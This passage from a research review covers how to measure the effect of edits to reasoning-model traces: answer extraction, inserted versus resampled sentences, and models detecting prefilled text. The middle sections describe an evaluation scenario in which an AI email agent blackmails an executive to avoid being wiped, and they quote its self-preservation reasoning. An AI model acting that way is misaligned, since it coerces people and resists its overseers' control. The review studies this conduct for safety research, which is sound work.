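The set-up barely changed how much the trace helped, but it greatly changed whether the model deferred to the trace. A deletion test would have given the two set-ups similar scores. A test that corrupts the trace's conclusion but leaves the source text intact is closer to the conflict condition, and its reliance score could be high or low depending on where the researcher pasted the trace.

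The evidence comes before the trace in the thinking set-up but after it in the new request. Li and colleagues found that this difference in order accounts for most of the gap in two of the three models. As in Garcia's experiments, the model tends to follow what it read last. Most of the trace's benefit also came from its last line, which on its own kept accuracy within 2 points of the full trace in two Qwen3 models.

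Letting the model reason again corrected most of the conflicts, but telling it to verify the trace did not. This fits the recoveries that Zhou and colleagues saw and is another reason to let the model write before it answers.

### Turning the output into an answer

A model that is allowed to finish can state its answer in any form, so scoring it requires a rule for extracting the answer. Forcing an answer partly avoids this problem. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of rule affects scores. They ran five open reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and scored the responses with five extraction rules. They followed the common practice of counting a response as wrong if the rule found no answer.

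| Rule | What counts as the answer | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | An exact phrase such as "answer is X" | Qwen3-8B |
| Flexible extract | An option letter near the end of the text | Qwen3-8B |
| Answer-is-correct | The strict phrases plus variants such as "X is the answer" | Qwen3-14B |
| Last extract | The last single capital letter | Qwen3-14B |
| Instructed format | A format that the prompt asks for | Not stated; unimpressive for the Qwen3 models |

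The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not rank first under any of the first four rules. The differences in results between the rules had little to do with what the models knew. In one response, Qwen3-32B put the text of the correct option inside a mathematical box instead of its letter. The strict rule extracted nothing, another rule picked up a letter from the middle of the reasoning, and the rule that takes the last capital letter extracted the "C" of a unit in the option's text. The flexible rule identified the answer correctly.

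Unfinished reasoning made this worse. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs hit the token limit before the thinking ended. Even with the best rule for each model, 4.4% to 55.3% of these outputs had no recognisable answer. The low figures came from rules that accept almost any capital letter, so they record a stray letter when there is no answer. With those rules, more than half of the unfinished outputs counted as wrong.

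This matters in an editing experiment when the edit changes how the model phrases its ending. Suppose a researcher deletes the check from the 48 + 76 + 39 trace and lets the model finish. All three endings below give the right answer.

| Ending | Number straight after "answer is" | Last number in the text |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 163." | 163 | 163 |
| "The total is 163, since 124 + 39 works out." | none | 39 |
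| "The answer is 48 + 76 + 39 = 163." | 48 | 163 |

If the model reaches 163 in every run but uses the second form in 2 of 100 unedited runs and 12 of 100 edited ones, measured accuracy would fall by ten points under either rule, even though deleting the check had no effect on the answer. This spurious drop is larger than the six points assumed earlier for a check that really works. Such a shift in form is plausible because a model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, which the edit changes.

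Jo and colleagues propose *Answer Regeneration* as an alternative to extraction rules. They give the model the question and its own output again, turn its reasoning mode off, add the prefix "Answer:", and read off the result. Scores were 1.2 to 5 points higher than with the best rule for each model, and Qwen3-32B moved to the top of its family. When people labelled 300 cases in which the two methods disagreed, regeneration matched their labels much more often than the rules did.

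Regenerating the answer with a prefix works well for ranking models, but it is less safe for measuring the effect of an edit. The prefix is another cue, and the model can see the question, so it may give an answer that the output doesn't contain. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one in the text. If an edit leaves a trace without a conclusion, regeneration will supply one, and the results won't show the damage.

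### Controls for the cue and the scoring rule

The most useful control is to let the model continue without a cue from the same prefixes in both arms. If the edit changes forced answers but not finished ones, as the planted correction did, the researcher should report the result as what the model says when interrupted. If running full continuations for every trace is impractical, running them on a random subset would at least show whether the two measures agree.

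An experiment that has to rely on forced answers should use several cues with different wordings and report the effect for each. An effect that appears with only one wording probably comes from the cue. If the model samples its answers, the researcher should also repeat each cue on the same prefix, because some of the disagreement between wordings may be chance. The choice between greedy and sampled answers seems to matter less. When Zhou and colleagues compared them, accuracy differed by only 0.7 points.

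Researchers should fix the extraction rule before looking at the edited runs and use the same rule in both arms. If they choose among five reasonable rules afterwards, they can easily end up with the one that gives the largest effect. A second rule is still worth running as a check. Zhou and colleagues rescored 192 continuations with a stricter parser, and no answer changed between right and wrong.

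Grading can fail even when the answer is extracted correctly. Mo and colleagues found that one answer was marked wrong in their stored results because its two terms were in a different order from the reference answer. This error appeared in six of their 18 test conditions and changed accuracy by one point in each.

Finally, each arm needs its own count of outputs with no recognisable answer. Take 100 runs per arm:

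| Arm | 163 | Another number | No recognisable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Edited | 80 | 5 | 15 |

Counting missing answers as wrong gives an effect of 15 points. Leaving them out gives 95/98 against 80/85, an effect of about 3 points. If the missing answers could be either right or wrong, the true effect lies anywhere between 0 and 17 points. Reading the 17 unrecognised outputs by hand, without knowing which arm they came from, would take little effort and narrow that range.

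Some of those outputs may contain no answer because the model ran out of tokens. Running out can be a real effect of the edit, so these outputs should be counted separately from those with unusually phrased answers. An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much they can affect the measured success rate. The researchers sampled continuations from the same 12 prefixes, whose original traces had ended wrong, but did not force an answer at the token limit. Only 16% of the continuations were correct, which looked like a severe loss. But 76% had reached the limit without answering, and about two thirds of the rest were correct. In the later matched study, which forced an answer whenever the limit was reached, 50% of the continuations from these prefixes were correct. The researchers had to force an answer in 85 of those 96 continuations, compared with 28 of 96 in the matched group.

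## Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

A cue for the final answer is text the model would not have written at that point. The same is usually true of a sentence that a researcher writes and inserts into the middle of a trace. To test how much this matters, Macar and colleagues either inserted a sentence from elsewhere or sampled from the model until it wrote one with a similar meaning. The sentences the model wrote changed its decisions much more than the inserted ones.

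### The blackmail scenario

Most of their experiments use a scenario from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by models that act as agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it in seven minutes and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe. The researchers also used a whistleblowing scenario, in which the model may expose private information.

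They ran the blackmail scenario on four open models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Nemotron Ultra (a version of Llama 3.1) and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The researchers introduced sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences or alternatives, suggested a pause, or questioned the approach. Any of these might steer a model away from blackmail. For the off-policy versions, they wrote some sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in different contexts. For the on-policy version, the model wrote a batch of candidates for the next sentence, and the researchers kept those whose embeddings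 were close to the intended meaning.

The interventions targeted the five sentences in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, which measures how much the outcomes of finished runs change when a sentence is resampled. Choosing positions by this score could favour resampling, but the results were similar at randomly chosen positions, so the choice of position probably doesn't explain the difference.

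### What the sentences changed

Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

Macar and colleagues also examined the model's immediate reaction, using the 128 characters before and after each insertion. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept to its plan, or changed its plan.

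| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail / whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail / whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail / whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4% / 7.1% | 21.1% / 5.5% | 67.4% / 87.4% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 14.0% | 10.7% / 7.5% | 64.7% / 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 25.7% | 9.7% / 3.8% | 64.2% / 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 17.8% | 10.3% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 77.8% |

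The models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. In their ICLR slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant", and so ignores or overwrites it.

That can't be the whole explanation for the blackmail results. Off-policy sentences changed the plan at first in nearly two thirds of cases, only about 3 to 5 points less often than resampled sentences (67.4%), yet the blackmail rate barely moved. The model may have returned to its old plan later, outside the 256-character window, or the new plan may have been no better. In one example, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" into a trace about Johnson's passcode. The model dropped the passcode and began to consider using his affair against him, which counts as a change of plan.

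Who wrote the sentence can't explain the difference either, because a language model continues from the text it is given. If a researcher wrote exactly the sentence that the model would have sampled, the continuations would have the same distribution. Any difference has to come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could follow almost anything, while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came straight after the model had speculated that Johnson's girlfriend might have his passcode. A handwritten objection to that specific idea might have worked just as well.

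In another experiment, an agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote more probable insertions, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. The result is also consistent with the generic sentences being too vague to change much, since a vague sentence can easily be probable.

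### The reverse pattern on mathematics

When Macar and colleagues repeated the test on problems from the MATH dataset, the models ignored resampled sentences more often than any other kind.

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Average effect (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% | 3.59 |
| Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 |
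| Same model, other context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 3.54 |
| Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% | 3.84 |

The last column measures the size of the local effect by comparing the text before and after the intervention. Resampled sentences score highest and handwritten ones lowest, but handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, so the two measures can't both be good summaries of influence.

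Macar and colleagues suggest that handwritten sentences do better here because a mathematical correction depends less on context. It's also possible that the categories work badly for mathematics. Reasoning models write sentences like "let me think about this again" so routinely that they may normally carry on with the same calculation afterwards, which the classifier would record as no effect.

Either way, the blackmail results don't show that a foreign sentence will understate the effect of a check in an arithmetic problem. In the 48 + 76 + 39 example, a handwritten "wait, that looks wrong" could easily have more influence than anything the model would have written there. Researchers have to measure the direction of the error for each kind of task.

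### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling a single sentence can also miss its effect, because a model whose checking sentence is removed may write another one a few lines later.

If the model writes another check after one is deleted, the measured effect of the deletion can shrink a great deal. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time with a check and 85% of the time without one. If it writes another check in 80% of its continuations after the deletion, its accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 85% = 94.6%. The deletion then appears to lower accuracy by only 2.4 points, although having no check at all lowers it by 12.

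Macar and colleagues measure how stubbornly an idea returns with a score they call *resilience*. They compute it as follows:

1. Resample from the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, go to that new sentence and resample from there.
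4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

They then use the runs in which the idea has disappeared completely to calculate *counterfactual++ importance*:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The formula is the same as for ordinary counterfactual importance, except that every later sentence Tⱼ, not just the replacement, must differ in meaning from Sᵢ.

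The stricter condition changed the findings about blackmail. All categories of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary score, but planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten to expose the affair, stood out under the new one. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes are equally likely at first, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points, and the shift is smaller if one outcome dominates. Self-preservation sentences also disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category.

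Macar and colleagues infer that the self-preservation sentences were mostly justifications added after the fact. They call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. That caution is sensible because a model could act on the threat of being wiped without saying so.

Counterfactual++ can also introduce bias because it selects runs by what the model wrote later. A model may be more likely to check a calculation again when its working looks suspicious. The runs with no check would then be the ones where the calculation had gone smoothly, and their high accuracy would make checking look useless. Resampling from each point where the removed idea reappears reduces this bias, because researchers don't have to discard every run in which it returns. But some runs may still contain the idea after the maximum number of rounds, and this is most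 likely for the ideas the model relies on most.

### Choosing a sentence by its meaning

Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have a similar difficulty. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses the term *aliasing* for the tendency of a text's attributes to occur together. Optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion, so the "natural" effect of optimism includes some of the effect of the emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead tries to estimate the effect of one attribute alone, averaged over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. This requires approximating the rest of the text, and a poor approximation biases the estimate.

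Macar and colleagues measured something closer to a natural effect. For example, they selected resampled sentences that expressed doubt, but a sentence in which the model doubts its own plan may also name a flaw in the plan or introduce a new fact. Since both arms share the same prefix, the sentence as a whole caused the change, but it is uncertain whether the doubt or something that came with it was responsible.

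Continuing from the resampled sentences that don't express doubt, as a control, would narrow this down by showing what happens when the model writes something else at that point. Both groups would be on-policy, and both would replace the original sentence. In the running example, a researcher could sample many next sentences after "124 + 39 is 163", separate the checks from the rest, and let the model finish from each. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would estimate the effect of starting a check there.

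A fair comparison would also use only positions where resampling produced a suitable sentence. Resampling can supply an expression of doubt only where the model sometimes generates one, and at those positions the model may already be close to changing its decision. If handwritten sentences are also inserted where the model would never express doubt, their effect will look weaker for that reason alone.

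### Steps that never vary, and thresholds

Resampling needs variation in what the model writes, so it can't measure the effect of a check that always appears. If the model skips the check only rarely, the few runs without it may also be unusual in other ways.

The outcome has to vary as well. In a separate experiment on how models judge job applicants, Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because its decisions varied, and they used eight prompts on which it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. This let them detect quite small effects, such as a 7.5-point increase in that rate from the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed". If the model recommended an interview whatever it wrote, every sentence would score zero. The results therefore describe cases where the model's decision varies, and they may not apply to the many cases where a model is consistent.

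The similarity threshold matters just as much, because it determines when an idea counts as removed. Macar and colleagues set it at the median similarity in their data. That value depends on which sentences are in the data and has no particular connection to whether two sentences serve the same function. If the threshold is too high, a reworded check counts as removed, and if it is too low, unrelated sentences count as the check reappearing.

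False matches are especially troublesome for counterfactual++ in long traces. If each unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of at least one false match in 100 later sentences is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Counterfactual++ would then discard most of the clean runs, and those left would tend to be short.

Embeddings may be a poor guide to verification. "39 + 76 is 115" and "39 + 76 is 125" differ by one digit, but only one of them confirms the answer. Macar and colleagues used an older embedding model, bert-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens. The developers of Sentence Transformers have since deprecated a close relative, *nli-bert-large*, because its embeddings are low quality. The blackmail results may still be right, but repeating the analysis with a newer embedding model and several thresholds would take little work and would show how much the results depend on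 these choices.

### When foreign text is the question

Concern about unnatural inputs arose before work on reasoning traces, in research that removes words from a model's input to see which ones matter. A fall in the model's confidence might come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the altered input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a given trained model the edit clearly did cause the change, but the result may reflect accidents such as the model's random starting weights instead of what it learned from data.

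Inserting a sentence is an off-policy edit, so it measures how a model responds to text it didn't write, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to know. Jia and Mu say such edits can represent real situations involving tool outputs, retrieved documents, traces from other agents and malicious insertions. Responding to outside text is normal for agents, since tool results always come from outside the model.

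Jia and Mu also distinguish three ways models respond to an inserted error. After correcting their automatic labels with a language-model judge, they found that models silently bypassed the error in 45.3% of continuations, explicitly corrected it in 26.9%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%. Before this relabelling, the last figure was 43.0%, so the labelling method matters here as much as the edit.

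Longer foreign passages can have a much larger effect than the single sentences in the blackmail test. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took traces from problems a model could solve and inserted the opening fifth of the model's own trace for a different problem. Across 15 open models, accuracy on a shared set of maths questions fell from 100% to 74.9% on average. Some of the best models on standard benchmarks recovered least often. AM-Thinking-32B recovered only 33.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The inserted text came from the same model in another context, as in one of the off-policy conditions in the blackmail test, but was much longer.

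Foreign text can also persuade a model when it is relevant. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and made the model continue from the first few sentences of those traces, then from progressively more. The model chose the hinted answer increasingly often, usually without a sudden jump. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small follow-up, tried the traces on two other models. With the full trace, the rate of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a smaller DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. The end of a trace often reveals its conclusion, so some of this increase is probably copying. The gradual rise before the end is harder to explain as copying,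 and suggests that models readily follow foreign reasoning that fits the question.

The effect of inserted text also depends on whether it goes inside the model's reasoning or in a new user message. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed maths traces from Qwen3-4B at ten points and inserted "Wait", an unrelated word such as "turtle", or an instruction to solve the problem differently. The model then succeeded about as often as when they inserted nothing. Reasoning models often write "Wait" themselves, so unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain why inserting it didn't help. Sending the same texts as a new user message raised the success rate substantially. A new message also ends the model's turn and makes it start a fresh response, which may account for some of the improvement.

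The two approaches have also been compared directly as ways of steering models, in five settings that included blackmail by DeepSeek-R1. Inserting a prepared sentence at random points worked best in most of them. Resampling to remove unwanted phrases made little difference, and the same intention tended to reappear in other words.

This need not contradict the blackmail result, because the interventions were quite different. The steering text often directly stated the desired behaviour, such as "I will help with this request", and could appear about once in every tenth of the trace. Macar and colleagues inserted single sentences, many as vague as "I'm not sure". The resampling differed even more. In the steering comparison, it only avoided certain phrases, such as "leverage" in the blackmail setting, and accepted whatever the model wrote instead, whereas Macar and colleagues kept only sentences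 that expressed a chosen kind of hesitation. A researcher who resamples a verification step also has to choose between excluding phrases and selecting for meaning, and avoiding the words "let me check" is much easier than getting the model not to check.

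## Models that recognise text they did not write

So far, whether an edit counts as off-policy has depended on where the text came from. That is only a rough guide, and it would be better to measure how foreign the passage is to the model that continues from it. A researcher can ask the model whether someone changed its text, check whether it abandons the text, or look at the probabilities it assigns to the words, but these measures often give different results.

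### Detecting an edit and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish tampered output from its own. They measure both *detection* and *resistance*. To test detection, they ask the model, after it has responded, whether anyone inserted any of its earlier text, and it must answer "me" or "not me". A model shows resistance when its continuation moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual answer, even if it never mentions the insertion.

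Harmful text is a poor test of recognition. If a researcher starts the model's turn with a plan to take over the world and the model objects, it may have recognised that it did not write the text, or it may just refuse such content. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. For comparison, they also inserted text arguing for the option the model preferred.

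Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged its own unaltered text. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions placed in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open models detected almost none of the insertions.

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models (r = 0.08), and they seem to depend on different things. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the insertion argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. When another model reworded the insertion but kept its arguments, the odds of detection became 4.7 to 23 times as high in the three Claude models, with no consistent change in resistance.

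A second set of questions, about ethics and power-seeking, shows why the trivial choices were needed. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on tampered and untampered text, fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. It often treated the inserted position as its own mistake. Counting these objections as recognition would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the model recognised tampering.

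Detection also depends on what the model is asked or allowed to do. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy at detecting opposing insertions in its reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. But when Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue conversations in which another source had replaced one reply, each model mentioned tampering in under 1% of its continuations.

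Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found weaker detection in four large open reasoning models. The models did only modestly better than chance when warned that their traces might have been edited, and no better than chance without a warning. They detected edits to another model's traces about as well as edits to their own. In a further test on general-knowledge questions, the researchers told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it. The models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. An irrelevant replacement fact, like the one in LIFT's main score, is therefore probably much easier for a model to notice than a deletion.

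Models can also detect an edit through an artefact of the experimental set-up. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they used a visible thinking block instead. Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure, usually the visible tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging these insertions. The tag can't be the whole reason, because the paper's examples of untampered responses have it too.

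In agent transcripts, the evaluation software sometimes added tags to saved messages when it reloaded them. People viewing the transcripts couldn't see these tags, but Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes cited them as evidence. On one set of chat transcripts, the tags raised its attribution rate from 10% to 34%. Researchers who replay edited traces should inspect the raw text that reaches the model.

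### How a model reads its own text

A model's next-token probabilities provide a measure that doesn't rely on its verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

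In one experiment, five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Overall, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. The gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It was also nearly absent in a base model, which has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

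Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. When Asvin G. and Lindsey appended a single token to a fixed text, the change in entropy at the next position followed roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

so a token more surprising than the model expected made its next prediction less certain. To test whether surprise was the cause, they found directions in the model's internal activations that tracked it. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. Directions that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect when they tried the same thing, so not every correlated direction would have worked.

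If an unexpected sentence in an edited trace makes the model's next predictions less certain, sampled continuations will vary more, and the final answers may too. The edited arm could then show extra answer flips even if the original sentence had no influence. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy rather than final answers, so the size of this effect in reasoning traces is unknown.

They also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for explicit verdicts. The system prompt said there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of the model's response. The model had to answer the question, analyse its response and end with "prefilled" or "not prefilled". In one pair of prompts, the first asks the model to think of a food and the second asks it to describe haggis. When its response to the first prompt started with a prefill about haggis, the model usually answered "prefilled".

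The researchers then replaced the model's stored internal record of the first prompt with its record of the second, without changing the visible text. Across five topics, the swap lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite manipulation could produce a false "prefilled" verdict in all eight topics tested. This suggests that the model compares the response with what it would have intended to write, given the question.

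The swap worked even after the model had finished its response. The part of the swap along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore report no tampering even though the edit has changed its predictions. Most of this evidence comes from one older model and simple prompts, and none comes from agents, whose traces mix their own text with tool results.

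Simpler measurements on more models also show that an edit can disturb a model's predictions without the model reporting it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an odd word, such as "scarf", while the model was writing. Average surprise over the next eight tokens rose in all 19 open models, but fewer than 0.1% of replies said that someone had substituted a word. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20b, remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a third of that rise and remarked on the word in 46%.

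### Reasoning spliced in from elsewhere

Longer splices help to separate the effect of foreign authorship from that of irrelevant content. The recovery rates that Li and Goyal found after inserting reasoning about a different question come from one of their "twin tests". The other measures *guidability*, which is whether a model can build on correct reasoning from a stronger one. They took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its thinking with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. On a shared set of maths problems, none of the ten models tested then succeeded more than 9.2% of the time.

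Rejection of foreign text doesn't seem to explain that result, because what the text was about mattered far more in these tests than which model wrote it. Li and Goyal also tried the guidance on problems each model could already solve every time, and accuracy stayed between 98% and 99.7%. The models might have solved these problems without using the guidance, but another model's writing clearly didn't derail them. Distracting text from other models also did about as much damage as distracting text from the model itself. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time from other models' text and 33.4% of the time from its own.

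The position of the splice also affected recovery. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from an irrelevant passage 21% of the time when it came at the start of the trace, and 90.5% when it came 60% of the way through. Keeping the model's own first paragraph, which usually restates the question, raised the 21% to 74.5%. A control edit therefore has to go in the same place as the edit under test.

Li and Goyal began each distracting passage with "Wait. Let me think" to make the transition look natural, so this phrase may have prompted some of the re-checking. Inserting "Wait" alone had little effect in experiments by Jeon and colleagues, but a recovery test should still compare splices with and without the opening phrase.

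### Rejected splices and new checks

If a model rejects an edit, an important step can look unimportant. Suppose a researcher edits the check in the 48 + 76 + 39 trace to give 173, and the answer would change in 30% of runs if the model always continued from the edited check. If the model discards the edited check and redoes the sum in 60% of runs, the answer changes in only 0.4 × 30% = 12% of runs.

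Whether the model recognised the text as foreign or just noticed that the sum was wrong doesn't affect this calculation, but it does affect the interpretation. The model is robust to a bad check if it would have caught its own error in the same way, but not if it rejects only foreign text. Comparing inserted errors with errors the model makes when resampled would help to distinguish these cases. Plausible artificial errors may not be a good enough substitute for the model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on a broad set of artificial errors was not enough to teach models to correct their own mistakes.

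The opposite problem arises when the edit makes the model start checking. Suppose the researcher replaces a step that checks a sum with an irrelevant fact, and the model writes "wait, that has nothing to do with this" and adds the numbers again. This new check may correct a mistake in the first calculation, so that removing the original check appears harmless. It may also introduce an error where the first calculation was right, and the researcher would wrongly attribute that error to the missing check.

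Edits can greatly change how much a model checks its reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reports that irrelevant or misleading insertions can more than triple the length of a trace. Paraphrasing, which researchers often treat as harmless, shortened traces, reduced expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy.

A useful control inserts the irrelevant fact and keeps the original check. If the answers change about as much as they do when the fact replaces the check, the insertion is probably responsible. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) uses a similar control, a harmless prefill of the same length, and finds that this control can make a model disown its response more often than the prefill under test does.

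### Measuring how unnatural an edit is

The likelihood of the edited text is the most direct measure, but raw probability can mislead because it ignores how spread out the model's predictions are. Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and two others 5% each, and the edit contains one of the 5% tokens. That token's surprisal is 3.0 nats, while the entropy (the average surprisal the model's predictions imply) is only 0.4 nats. If the model instead gives 20 tokens a 5% chance each, any of them also has a surprisal of 3.0 nats, but so does the average token at that position, so the edit doesn't stand out.

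Subtracting entropy from surprise and averaging over the passage corrects for this:

excess surprise = (1/n) Σ (Sₜ − Hₜ)

For text that the model samples at temperature 1, the expected value is zero. At lower temperatures it is usually negative, so it is best to compare the edit with sentences the model writes at the same point under the same settings. An edit that scores higher than 99 of 100 such sentences is unusual for that point. The highest single value is also worth reporting, because one wrong digit can have little effect on the average of a long sentence. A deletion leaves no new text to score, but the researcher can score the sentence after the gap with and without the deleted passage.

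These measurements require both token probabilities and prefilling, so they aren't possible for many closed models. Among the closed models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), only Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a partial prefill. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not.

Researchers can also compare detection rates between the edited and unedited arms. If the model answers "not me" in 30% of edited runs and 28% of unedited ones, it is hardly detecting the edit. Researchers should ask the question only after recording the final answer, because a notice like the 50% one could change the behaviour under study. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance about possible prefills, its resistance to opposing insertions rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. If detection is high, rewriting the edits in the model's own style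 may help. Showing the writer of the insertions five of the model's own responses cut Opus 4.5's detection rates in the three positions from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, but resistance fell less.

The third check is to count new re-checking passages after the edit in each arm, excluding words the researcher inserted. Searching for "wait" isn't enough, because in the trivial-choice experiments only 4.9% of the continuations in which Opus 4.5 resisted had a hard break such as "wait" or "hold on". Softer turns such as "actually" appeared in 62.6%, and 40.3% returned to the usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Someone has to read a sample or have a language model classify it. Dropping the runs with a new check would not be safe, because it selects runs by what happened after the edit, as counterfactual++ does.

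Low likelihood does not prove that the model noticed the edit or that the edit changed its answer. It also does not prove that the text is off-policy, since models sometimes write improbable sentences, including mistakes. High likelihood does not guarantee that inserted text will affect the model as its own sentences would, since Macar and colleagues found that even fairly probable insertions had less effect than resampled sentences.

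Likelihood also can't separate odd wording from wrong content. In the running example, a check that ends in 173 is improbable mainly because the sum is wrong. A researcher who kept only high-likelihood edits would throw out most corrupted checks, which are needed to test whether the model responds to a failed verification.

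## Self-verification steps scored as having little effect

Several research groups have concluded that much of the checking reasoning models do has little effect on their answers. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it looks useful but has little causal influence on the answer, and they classify some self-verification steps as decorative. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes checking as overused, because it takes many tokens and seldom changes the outcome. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing text that looks like deliberation.

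If these low scores are right, a check in the trace shouldn't make a reader trust the answer more. But a check can leave the answer unchanged either because the model didn't use it or because the answer was already right, and much of the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Counting changed answers

The largest count comes from Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and the researchers treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification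 Dilemma* similarly reports that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier work.

These counts are observational, since they come from unedited traces. A check that finds no error leaves a correct answer unchanged, however carefully the model carried it out. In an invented example, a model checks each of 1,000 first answers once, and 950 of them are right. It corrects 30 of the 50 errors and never spoils a right answer. Checking therefore removes 60% of the errors, even though 97% of the checks change nothing.

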